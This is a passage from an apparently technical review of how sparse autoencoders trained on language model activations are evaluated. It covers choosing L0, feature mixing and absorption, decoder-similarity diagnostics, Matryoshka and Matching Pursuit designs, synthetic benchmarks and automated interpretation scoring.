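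Many comparisons use one training run per setting. Two ordinary SAEs on the layer 20 MLP of Gemma-7B, with identical listed settings, had L0 values of 68.1 and 75.6 and recovered 84.2% and 85.6% of the loss. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 74.9 recovered 91.4%, a lead much larger than the difference between the two ordinary SAEs, but a claimed gain of one percentage point would be smaller than that difference. McDougall and colleagues include repeated runs with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at some sites. A frontier can also improve with every extra run, because only the best runs count towards it, so the methods being compared should get the same number of runs.

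A single SAE per method settles the comparison only if one dominates the other. Otherwise, drawing a straight line between two of a method's SAEs tends to underestimate that method, because the trade-off curve usually lies above the line. Suppose a new method produces an SAE with an L0 of 70 that recovers 97.3% of the loss, and the old method's nearest SAEs are A and C from the earlier example. The line between A and C passes through 97.2% at an L0 of 70, slightly below the new SAE, but an SAE trained with the old method at that L0 might recover 97.5%. Gao and colleagues interpolated on logarithmic axes, where the curves are probably straighter, but training another SAE near the L0 in question is safer.

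The choice of axes can make the same gap look negligible or large. At an L0 of about 28, the Gated SAE in the table recovered 98.5% of the loss and the ordinary SAE recovered 97.2%. This gap takes up about 1% of the plot's height on an axis from 0 to 100%, and about a third on an axis from 96 to 100%. A logarithmic axis for delta loss clearly shows the twofold difference between 0.49 and 0.25 nats, but it would give the same space to the difference between 0.004 and 0.002 nats, which is smaller than the rounding error of a bfloat16 evaluation.

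## Choosing the right L0

In *Sparse but Wrong* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, even though a trade-off curve makes it look like a matter of preference. The correct value, which they call the true L0, is the average number of features present in an input. If an SAE has to use fewer latents than that, training changes the dictionary, and latents that could each represent one feature instead represent blends of several. This is called feature mixing or hedging.

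### Why a tight limit favors mixed latents

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each has a strength of 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs, feature 2 occurs alone on 10%, and both occur on another 10%. An SAE has two latents but may use only one per input.

If the latents point along the two features, the SAE perfectly reconstructs every input that contains only one feature. When both features are present, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected error is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.

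If the second latent's direction is instead the normalized sum of both features, (f₁ + f₂)/√2, inputs with both features lie exactly along it, so their error falls to zero. Feature 1 alone still has its own latent. For feature 2 alone, the mixed latent's best reconstruction is half of each feature, with an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Feature 2 appears alone with probability 0.10, so the expected error is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05.

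The mixed dictionary halves the error with the same number of active latents, so training on squared error favors it. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the mixed latent fires exactly when feature 2 is present, and a researcher who looked at the inputs that activate it would label it "feature 2". But adding its direction to the model's activations to steer the model would add just as much of feature 1 as of feature 2. The researchers suspect that mixing helps explain why steering with SAE latents often disappoints.

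### Experiments with known features

*Sparse but Wrong* first tests this on artificial activations with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. The researchers used BatchTopK autoencoders, which allow a fractional L0. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. At 1.8, they started training from the true dictionary, so any change had to come from the training loss. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the correlated feature, but none of one another.

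When the researchers made the correlation negative, the four latents picked up a negative amount of the shared feature. With no correlation, there was no mixing. Mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. Negative correlation may be more troubling for language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry could end up with small negative amounts of many unrelated topics.

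The larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned every feature exactly when its L0 was 11, but with an L0 of 5 it mixed features in every latent, and the latents for common features were the worst. Even so, its squared error at an L0 of 5 was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary restricted to the same L0. The true dictionary had a higher error because it had to leave out six of the eleven features active on an average input and could not compensate for them.

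The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* finds the same when L0 is set much closer to its true value. It uses 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. With L0 set to 4, the post reports an error of 0.42 for the trained SAE and 0.53 for the correct dictionary.

### What the two theorems prove

The paper also proves that mixing features can lower the error in simple cases. Its first theorem covers two features and one latent per input, as in the calculation above. For features of equal strength, its formula implies that replacing one feature's direction with an equal blend of both lowers the error if the two features occur together more than half as often as the replaced feature occurs alone. The example meets this condition because the two features occur together as often as the replaced feature occurs alone.

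The second theorem covers any number of features and any limit K on the number of active latents. It tilts the latent for feature i slightly towards feature j:

lᵢ = (fᵢ + εfⱼ) / √(1 + ε²)

Sometimes latent i fires on an input that contains feature j, but latent j is not among the K selected. Tilting latent i toward feature j by a small amount ε then recovers a little of feature j and lowers the squared error by about 2ε mᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error changes only in proportion to ε². For small ε the reduction outweighs these changes, so the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent would move away from it. In the example, tilting the first latent by ε = 0.1 lowers the error from 1 to 0.80 when both features are present and raises it from 0 to 0.01 when feature 1 is alone. The expected error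 falls from 0.10 to 0.082.

The theorems don't quite match the experiments, however. They assume a fixed limit of K latents for each input, as in TopK, and the argument applies whenever some input contains more than K features, even if the average is below K. In the two-feature example, inputs contain 0.5 features on average, and the limit is 1. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 0.5 could use two latents for inputs that contain both features and none for inputs that contain neither, so it would have no error with the true dictionary.

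For TopK autoencoders, removing all pressure to mix features would therefore require a K as high as the largest number of features in any input, which may be far above the true L0. The paper did not test TopK. It predicts that its BatchTopK results will carry over, but its theorem suggests that a TopK autoencoder set to the true L0 would still mix features.

The theorem also predicts positive mixing for any two features that occur together. In the experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. The paper treats negative mixing as a consequence of the theorem, but the product mᵢmⱼ is always positive.

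The decoder offset, which the theorems leave out, is a more likely explanation. Suppose the SAE often omits some feature, and the average amount missing is a when latent 1 fires and b when it doesn't. The offset can add b on every input, so the best amount for latent 1 to add is a − b. This is positive if the feature tends to occur with latent 1, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

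### What goes wrong when L0 is too high

If an SAE is allowed too many active latents, several dictionaries can reconstruct its input equally well, so training on squared error does not favor the correct one. For the same two features, at 0 and 90 degrees, an SAE that can use both latents on every input has zero error with latents at −10 and 100 degrees, just as it does with latents at the true angles. It can represent feature 1, for instance, as 1.05 times the first latent plus 0.18 times the second.

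Setting L0 too high is a milder problem than setting it too low, where training favors the wrong dictionary. In the 50-feature experiment, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many features correctly. But the damage grows as L0 rises further above the true value. In *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, where the true L0 was about 5, an L0 of 6 left some latents slightly wrong and an L0 of 8 left most of them badly wrong.

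Whether training approaches the true L0 from above or below also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the researchers moved L0 gradually to 11 over 25,000 training steps, then held it there for 5,000. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, while those that started at 2 still had many incorrect ones. The researchers think the mixed latents form a local minimum that training can't easily leave. Five thousand steps is a short time to recover, so longer training might correct more of these features, but starting high has little downside. Many training recipes already do this by raising the sparsity penalty gradually from zero.

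### A diagnostic based on the decoder

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so the researchers looked for signs of mixing in the SAE itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike. For a dictionary with h latents and directions dᵢ, the paper defines

c_dec = 2 / (h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of latents. This is the average absolute cosine similarity between two latents. In the two-feature example, it is 0 for the true dictionary, 0.71 for the one with the mixed latent, and 0.34 for the one with latents at −10 and 100 degrees.

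In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When the researchers represented the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, so that their directions overlapped, the minimum was still at roughly 11.

If every latent contains an amount γ of the same extra feature, the similarity of each pair of latents rises by about γ², so an amount of 0.2 adds 0.04. That would stand out in a language model, since random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b's residual stream have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. But if just 1% of the latents share the feature, about one pair in 10,000 is affected and the average barely changes. The diagnostic can therefore detect widespread mixing but not a few bad latents.

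Using c_dec to choose L0 also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. If a language model represents related concepts with similar directions, a correct dictionary would have a higher c_dec than one that separates them artificially. c_dec would also be a poor guide for SAEs trained with a penalty on similar directions, such as those of Jin and colleagues, because the penalty lowers c_dec whether or not the latents match features.

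### Results on language models

The researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens and three random seeds for each L0. They compared c_dec with sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a known concept from only a few latents.

For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, much as in the artificial data. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise, which the paper calls the elbow, was at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing performance also peaked there.

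For autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with a billion tokens, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The elbow again roughly matched the L0 at which probing performance peaked. At L0s above the elbow, JumpReLU autoencoders kept much more of their probing performance than BatchTopK ones.

If these values are right, most published SAEs are too sparse. The researchers found that most SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, had an L0 below 100. The L0 targets of Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3 collection are also below 200. But the right L0 depends on the model and is lower for narrower dictionaries, so an elbow at 200 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents doesn't show that 100 is too low for one of 16,000.

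The agreement between c_dec and probing is the best evidence that the effect exists in real models, because the two measures have little in common. This agreement supports a lower bound on L0 more strongly than an exact value. The paper gives no formula for the elbow, so readers have to locate it partly by eye. The researchers recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and alongside other tests where these are available. They think it is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where an SAE may have no labeled concepts to probe for.

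Good probing results are also weak evidence that L0 is not too high. Chanin points out that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so probing accuracy suffers little when a latent fires too often. On synthetic data, he found that latent directions still matched the known feature directions well as L0 rose, but the accuracy with which latents fired on the right inputs peaked and then declined for most SAE designs. The best L0 may therefore depend on whether the latents are used to steer a model, which requires accurate directions, or to detect concepts, which requires latents to fire on the right inputs.

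A single L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The researchers projected Gemma activations onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK autoencoders, expecting mixed latents to produce a wide spread around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. It was narrowest at 750, but a separate group of large projections appeared there. The researchers suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so it can equal the true L0 even if many individual rates are wrong.

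### A harder synthetic test

The SAE in the 50-feature experiment has exactly one latent for each feature, which makes the experiment easier. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 16,384 features that overlap in 768 dimensions, some arranged in hierarchies, with a true L0 of 34. They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents.

No design recovered the features cleanly at any L0 between 15 and 45, although an L0 of 11 had done so in the smaller experiment. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but also fired more often when the features were absent. The best SAEs reached an F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974. The researchers describe an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most designs. That is below 34, as expected with a quarter as many latents as features.

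*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used the same data with L0 values of 20 and 100, and measured how closely the best-matching latent direction agreed with each true one:

| Design | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

All four designs did better at nearly three times the true L0 than at a value moderately below it. This fits the view that setting L0 too low is worse than setting it too high. However, the measure does not account for whether latents fire on the right inputs, and no SAE in the table had an L0 near 34. Matryoshka autoencoders came last here but had the best directions in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, so other training choices seem to matter at least as much as L0.

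### How far the argument carries over

The theorems and toy experiments show that squared error favors mixed latents when the data are sums of linear features, but researchers have to infer whether this holds for other data.

The argument is about squared error, and loss recovered could rank the dictionaries differently. Loss recovered can't be measured on the toy data because there is no language model to test. If a model's predictions were equally sensitive to both features in the earlier example, splicing in the mixed dictionary would probably damage them less than splicing in the true one, which has higher squared error.

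But suppose the model used only feature 1, and the first latent fired when both features were present. The true dictionary would then always return the right amount of feature 1. The mixed dictionary would add half a unit of feature 1 to every input that contains only feature 2, which would damage the predictions more. Later layers use many features at once, though, so an SAE with too low an L0 can probably beat the true dictionary on loss recovered as well, but this is an inference from the squared-error result.

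A language model may also not have a true L0. In the toy data, each feature is either clearly present or absent. A real activation might contain a few strong features and a long tail of ever weaker ones, so the number present would depend on how strong a feature must be to count. Raising L0 would then gradually reduce mixing, but no value would eliminate it. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked about nearly infinitely many features of declining importance. The reply was that hopefully only a small number are active on any one input, but the experiments can't test this assumption.

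A higher L0 also has a drawback, because it gives a researcher more latents to consider at every token. An L0 of 200 means about 200 latents per token, which for the Gemma SAEs would be nearly a tenth of the number of dimensions in the activation. If low-L0 latents are mixtures of concepts, an explanation that uses fewer of them is not as simple as it looks. Still, someone who wants a rough summary of the strongest concepts in a text might reasonably accept some mixing.

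### Training without knowing the true L0

The most direct method is to train SAEs over a wide range of L0 values, including several hundred, and look for the elbow in c_dec and the peak in probing performance. This takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried to find the right L0 within one training run. Their procedure changes L0 every 100 steps, estimates whether c_dec rose or fell, and adjusts L0 to reduce c_dec. L0 has to start high and decrease slowly, because letting it drop too low even briefly can do lasting damage to the SAE. The procedure worked very well on the toy data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, since c_dec is noisy, responds to changes in L0 with a delay, and is nearly flat just above the elbow.

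JumpReLU autoencoders may need less help finding the right L0. In the 50-feature experiment, a JumpReLU training method from Anthropic produced an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients. This is plausibly because the penalty for each active latent levels off at a fixed maximum, while omitting a clearly present feature adds its full squared strength to the error. As long as the coefficient is well below that squared strength, dropping real features does not reduce the total loss.

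L0 would be less likely to settle if many features were only faintly present, because each increase in the sparsity coefficient would remove a few more. On Gemma, the researchers obtained JumpReLU autoencoders with L0 values far above 300, so the coefficient still affected L0. Training methods that force L0 to a chosen target, such as the one used for Gemma Scope 2, make autoencoders easier to compare but prevent L0 from settling on its own.

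*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* proposes training on two values of L0 at once:

loss = L_low + λ × L_high

Here L_low is the squared error when the SAE may use k₁ latents, and L_high is the squared error when it may use k₂. The high-L0 loss discourages mixing, and the low-L0 loss discourages the arbitrary solutions that appear when L0 is too high. The post used k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 8 on the 20-feature data, where the true L0 is about 5. With λ = 1 the SAE still mixed features, but with λ = 20 it recovered all of them. This is promising because neither k₁ nor k₂ matched the true L0. However, the post found the successful λ by comparing the latents with the known features, which isn't possible on a language model. It doesn't report a test of the method on a language model.

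Other methods let the number of active latents vary with the input. *Sparse but Wrong* describes AFA (approximate feature activation), which assumes that features are nearly perpendicular and adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. AFA seems to produce SAEs with a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a predictor of how many latents to use for each input, and penalizes the SAE if the average exceeds a budget. This could help with inputs that contain unusually many or few features, but the researcher still has to set the budget by hand.

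## How good scores can hide wrong features

Mixing features at a low L0 is only one way an SAE can score well on the trade-off curve despite having poor latents. An SAE can also lower its L0 by giving a combination of features its own latent, so that one latent is active instead of several.

In the extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited latents could give every activation its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly at an L0 of 1. No other SAE could score better on both measures, but Gao and colleagues call this solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting", because its latents would show nothing about what different activations have in common.

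In two dimensions, an SAE can get close to this for every possible activation with 32 evenly spaced latents, because a latent within 5.7 degrees of an activation reproduces at least 99% of the activation's squared length. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, the same accuracy would take more than 10⁵¹¹ latents. Real dictionaries are far smaller, but they only need extra latents for combinations of features that occur often, and a wider dictionary has room for more of those.

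### Splitting and composition

Feature splitting happens when several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one more general latent in a narrower one, as with the base64 latents in Bricken et al. Suppose a language model has one feature for punctuation marks in general and another for each kind of mark. Reconstructing a comma then takes two active latents, "punctuation mark" and "comma". If the dictionary instead has combined latents, such as "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and period", each mark needs only one. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower, but no latent represents punctuation in general, even if the model uses that concept.

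*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) also describes feature composition, in which one latent represents a combination of independent features, such as "red triangle". With ten colors and ten shapes, separate latents would need 20 dictionary entries and each colored shape would activate two, while combined latents would need 100 entries and each colored shape would activate only one. A researcher reading examples of the "red triangle" latent would find it clear, even though the model represents color and shape separately.

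Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". Both are easy to find, and a researcher can use them together. To detect splits, the group trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and counted each added latent as a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. In a typical split, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

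### Absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing wherever a more specific latent represents its direction instead. Suppose a general feature is present on 20% of tokens and a specific feature on 5%, always alongside the general one. Their directions are perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1 when present.

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
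| General latent fires on | 20% of tokens | 15% of tokens |
| Specific latent fires on | 5% of tokens | 5% of tokens |
| Specific latent points along | the specific feature | the sum of both features |
| Contribution to L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of its cases the general latent detects | 100% | 75% |

The two SAEs return the same reconstruction for every token, so they score the same on every measure of fidelity, including variance explained, loss recovered, delta loss and KL divergence. The SAE whose general latent misses a quarter of its cases has the lower L0, so it ranks as the better of the two.

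Absorption lowers the L1 penalty too. Without absorption, the latent values sum to 0.25 per token on average. With absorption, the specific latent has a value of √2 on 5% of tokens and the general latent has a value of 1 on 15%, so the average falls to about 0.22. L1 also falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general feature, so gradient descent can move toward absorption in small steps, whereas L0 falls only once the general latent switches off completely.

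TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees an active latent that they can use to reconstruct something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 12 artificial features with an L0 of 2. The features' firing probabilities imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, which absorption would reduce to 1.9. Only the dictionary with absorption fit within the limit, so the experiment doesn't show that BatchTopK would absorb features if L0 were high enough for the true dictionary to fit. In a language model, though, a freed latent could almost always reduce some remaining error.

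The calculation also assumes that features have fixed strengths. If the general feature varies in strength, a specific latent can't supply the right amount of it every time. Chanin and colleagues tested this with an L1-trained SAE and found partial absorption. When both features had a strength of 1, the specific latent supplied about 0.78 of the general feature and the general latent added the missing 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the general latent switched off. Partial absorption lowers L0 less than full absorption does, but the general latent is still misleading, because a value of 0.22 makes the feature look barely present when its strength is actually 1.

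### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, by having it name the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents that rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many correct cases, while those with a high L0 had the opposite problem.

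One layer 3 SAE, with an L0 of 59, has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe for words starting with S classifies it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

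The group then checked whether the model uses the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent's direction. Switching off the latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S over other letters, but had no significant effect after they removed that component.

They turned this check into an absorption rate:

1. Find the latent for a letter, or the group of latents if the letter's feature has split.
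2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each token, estimate how much every other latent contributes to the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count an absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction partly agrees with the probe's.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

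The group found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number of L1 and TopK autoencoders on other models. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Widening the dictionary is one of the most reliable ways to improve the trade-off curve, so a better curve can come with more absorption.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate. The metric doesn't count cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to the position where it makes its prediction.

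Absorption may also affect attempts to control the model. The researchers tried to make Gemma name a different letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on another. This worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others, and better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with 65,000. They didn't show that absorption caused the failures, but it could explain them, because switching off a latent that is already inactive has no effect.

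### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, are designed to remove the incentive for absorption. Each of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct the activation alone. Apart from a term that revives dead latents, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents only. For Gemma-2-2B, the group used dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

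Suppose the general latent from the earlier example is in a small dictionary and the specific latent is only in the full one. Without absorption, the small dictionary misses only the specific feature on 5% of tokens, so its expected error is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. With absorption, the general latent is also inactive on those tokens, so the small dictionary misses both features and its expected error is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The full dictionary has no error in either case, so absorption now raises the total loss.

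This only works if some nested dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048 latents, absorption has the same advantage as before. Bussmann and colleagues also tried picking the dictionary sizes at random during training, which would separate more pairs, but fixed sizes gave slightly better results on Gemma.

Nesting can also encourage mixing, because the small dictionaries have too few latents for all the features. In the example, adding 0.16 of the specific feature to the general latent's direction lets the small dictionary recover some of that feature and lowers the combined loss from 0.05 to about 0.042. The general latent then fires on all the right tokens, but its direction is slightly wrong.

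Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The Matryoshka SAE looks slightly worse on the trade-off curve, but its absorption rate is about a tenth as high. The two designs led to comparable language model loss at larger L0 values, which the researchers took as a sign that Matryoshka latents may better capture what the model uses. Training took about 50% longer with five nested dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

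Jin and colleagues try to prevent absorption without nested dictionaries. Their penalty treats a latent's values across a batch as a vector and sums the lengths of these vectors for latents with similar directions. In a batch of 100 tokens from the example, full absorption lowers the L1 sum, which scores each token separately, from 25 to about 22. But it raises the sum of the two vector lengths from √20 + √5 = 6.7 to √15 + √10 = 7.0, so the batch-level penalty discourages absorption.

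### Scores against known features

The first-letter test covers only 26 features. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could check every latent, because they knew all 16,384 features in their artificial data. The most common features are present on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.05%. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. In these trees, a child feature can be present only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is present at a time.

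They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, using five random seeds for each L0, and measured the quality of the latents in two ways:

- The F1 score measures how accurately each latent detects the feature that its direction matches best.
- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that agree best overall, and averages their absolute cosine similarities.

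The absorption example shows why cosine similarity and F1 score are both useful. The general latent points in exactly the right direction, but it misses a quarter of its cases, which lowers its F1 score to 0.86. The specific latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the specific feature, even though it fires on exactly the right tokens.

Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest F1 score, about 0.88, and the best MCC, but they explained variance poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor F1 and MCC. Someone choosing by the trade-off curve would therefore have picked a design with some of the worst latents. Counting dead latents would have led to the same choice, since Matching Pursuit had none and Matryoshka had many at an L0 of 15.

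It isn't quite fair to compare 0.88 with the average of 0.974 for probes trained on the activations. The probes cover only the 4,096 most frequent features, and each was trained on labeled examples and given its own tuned threshold. An SAE gets no labels, and some of its latents may match rarer features. Still, the probes show that the activations contain enough information to detect common features almost perfectly.

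### How Matching Pursuit fits noise

Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced, replace the usual encoder with a search:

1. Set the remainder r equal to the activation.
2. Find the latent whose direction d has the largest dot product with r.
3. Add d · r to that latent's value and subtract (d · r)d from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken k steps.

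An ordinary encoder computes all the latent values at once, so it can't adjust one latent to fit what the others have left out. Matching Pursuit can, which helps it reconstruct the activation, but the direction that best fits the remainder may not belong to a feature that is present.

Random directions can reconstruct part of a vector without identifying any features. By a rough calculation, the best match among 4,096 random directions removes about 1.6% of an unrelated vector's squared length in 768 dimensions, and about 4.8% in 256 dimensions, where directions overlap more. Ten such steps would remove roughly 15% in 768 dimensions and 39% in 256.

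Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance while the other designs explained less. But Matching Pursuit's F1 and MCC got worse. The researchers concluded that it was fitting superposition noise, the accidental overlap between feature directions. They suggest this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat, since a more flexible encoder has more ways to reduce reconstruction error without finding features.

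### What synthetic data cannot settle

SynthSAEBench shows that an SAE design can score best on reconstruction but recover features poorly. It can't show how large this conflict is in a language model, because nobody knows which settings would make the artificial data realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the right settings are unknown for the number of features and for their correlations, hierarchy and overlap. They estimate that the overlap in their data is similar to that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but the true number of features could be very different.

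The ranking of the designs may depend on these choices. Matryoshka training is meant for hierarchical features, which are common in the benchmark. Matryoshka kept its lead in latent quality when the researchers made the hierarchy deeper, but another design might do better on data with little hierarchy. When they made the strength of each feature vary much more, ordinary L1 autoencoders had the best MCC.

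Every feature in SynthSAEBench is also a single direction. Research that Anthropic reviewed in 2024 found that in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional space. Failure on the benchmark is therefore more informative than success. An SAE that can't recover single-direction features is unlikely to recover more complicated ones, but an SAE that does well might still fail on a language model.

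Synthetic data also can't show that a particular case of absorption in a language model is an error, because researchers decide which features are correct when they create the data. Since "short" always starts with S, its activation fits equally well with two separate features or a single feature for the word that includes its first letter. Choosing between these descriptions in a language model requires evidence of how later layers use the activation. The test on the "short" latent provides some, because it suggests that the model uses the same direction to identify the first letter of "short" as it does for other words starting with S.

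### The tanh penalty

Anthropic found a similar conflict in SAEs trained on a real language model, using human judgment instead of known features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues describe replacing the L1 penalty with

(A/B) tanh(Bx)

where x is a latent's value and A and B are constants. The aim was to avoid shrinkage. With A = 1 and B = 2, the slope of the penalty is 1 at x = 0, 0.07 at x = 1 and 0.001 at x = 2, while the slope of the L1 penalty is always 1. The tanh penalty therefore pushes weak activations towards zero but barely shrinks strong ones.

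SAEs trained with the tanh penalty were a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but the researchers found their latents much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to latents that fired too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B, or making small changes to the autoencoder, didn't fix it. They considered whether L1 works partly because it also penalizes strong activations. If the simplest version of this theory were right, a stronger tanh penalty would have eliminated the dense latents. It didn't, and they stopped pursuing the method.

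This evidence is suggestive but informal. The researchers gave no interpretability scores and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Later in 2024, after examining TopK and Gated SAEs, Anthropic wrote that the tanh result "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least for large dictionaries with a low L0. In a TopK autoencoder with 100 active latents per token, dozens of latents fired on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, but the dense latents seemed less worrying with 20 active latents per token. Sun and colleagues later found that many dense latents carry information the model uses, so a latent that is hard to label is not necessarily wrong.

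For the same comparison, Anthropic's researchers rated 100 latents from TopK, Gated and ordinary SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and found no discernible difference between the designs. The raters saw only examples where each latent fired fairly strongly, because the weakest activations would have revealed the design. This test can show whether a latent's strong activations share a theme, but it can't detect absorption, because the raters never see the cases where the latent should have fired but didn't.

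## Testing whether the features are useful

An SAE is useful if its latents help a person explain, detect or change something in the language model. Researchers have separate tests for each use. If the trade-off curve were a reliable guide, an SAE that recovers more loss at the same L0 would also do better on these tests.

### Explaining when a latent fires

Reading latents by hand is slow, so many groups have a language model do it. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use the following version of automated interpretation:

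1. Collect texts on which the latent fires, and highlight the tokens where it does.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to describe what activates the latent.
3. Mix four texts that activate the latent with ten random ones.
4. Give the model the description and the unmarked texts, and ask which of them activate the latent.

The score is the accuracy of these predictions over 1,000 latents that aren't dead. A judge that rejected all fourteen texts would score 71%. Scores generally rise with dictionary width, as loss recovered does. But lowering L0 often makes latents easier to interpret and always reduces fidelity, so moving along a single curve tends to improve one score and worsen the other.

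A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". On an earlier automated test, a description covering every "stop" scored well. It had high recall, because it covered every case where the latent fired, but low precision, because it also covered many cases where the latent didn't fire.

To measure both, they used Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent by short token patterns instead of English sentences. N2G takes a text that activates the latent and finds the shortest run of tokens, ending at the active one, that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens in the run with padding and treats a position as a wildcard if the replacement makes no difference. The patterns generally worked best for SAEs with many latents and a low L0.

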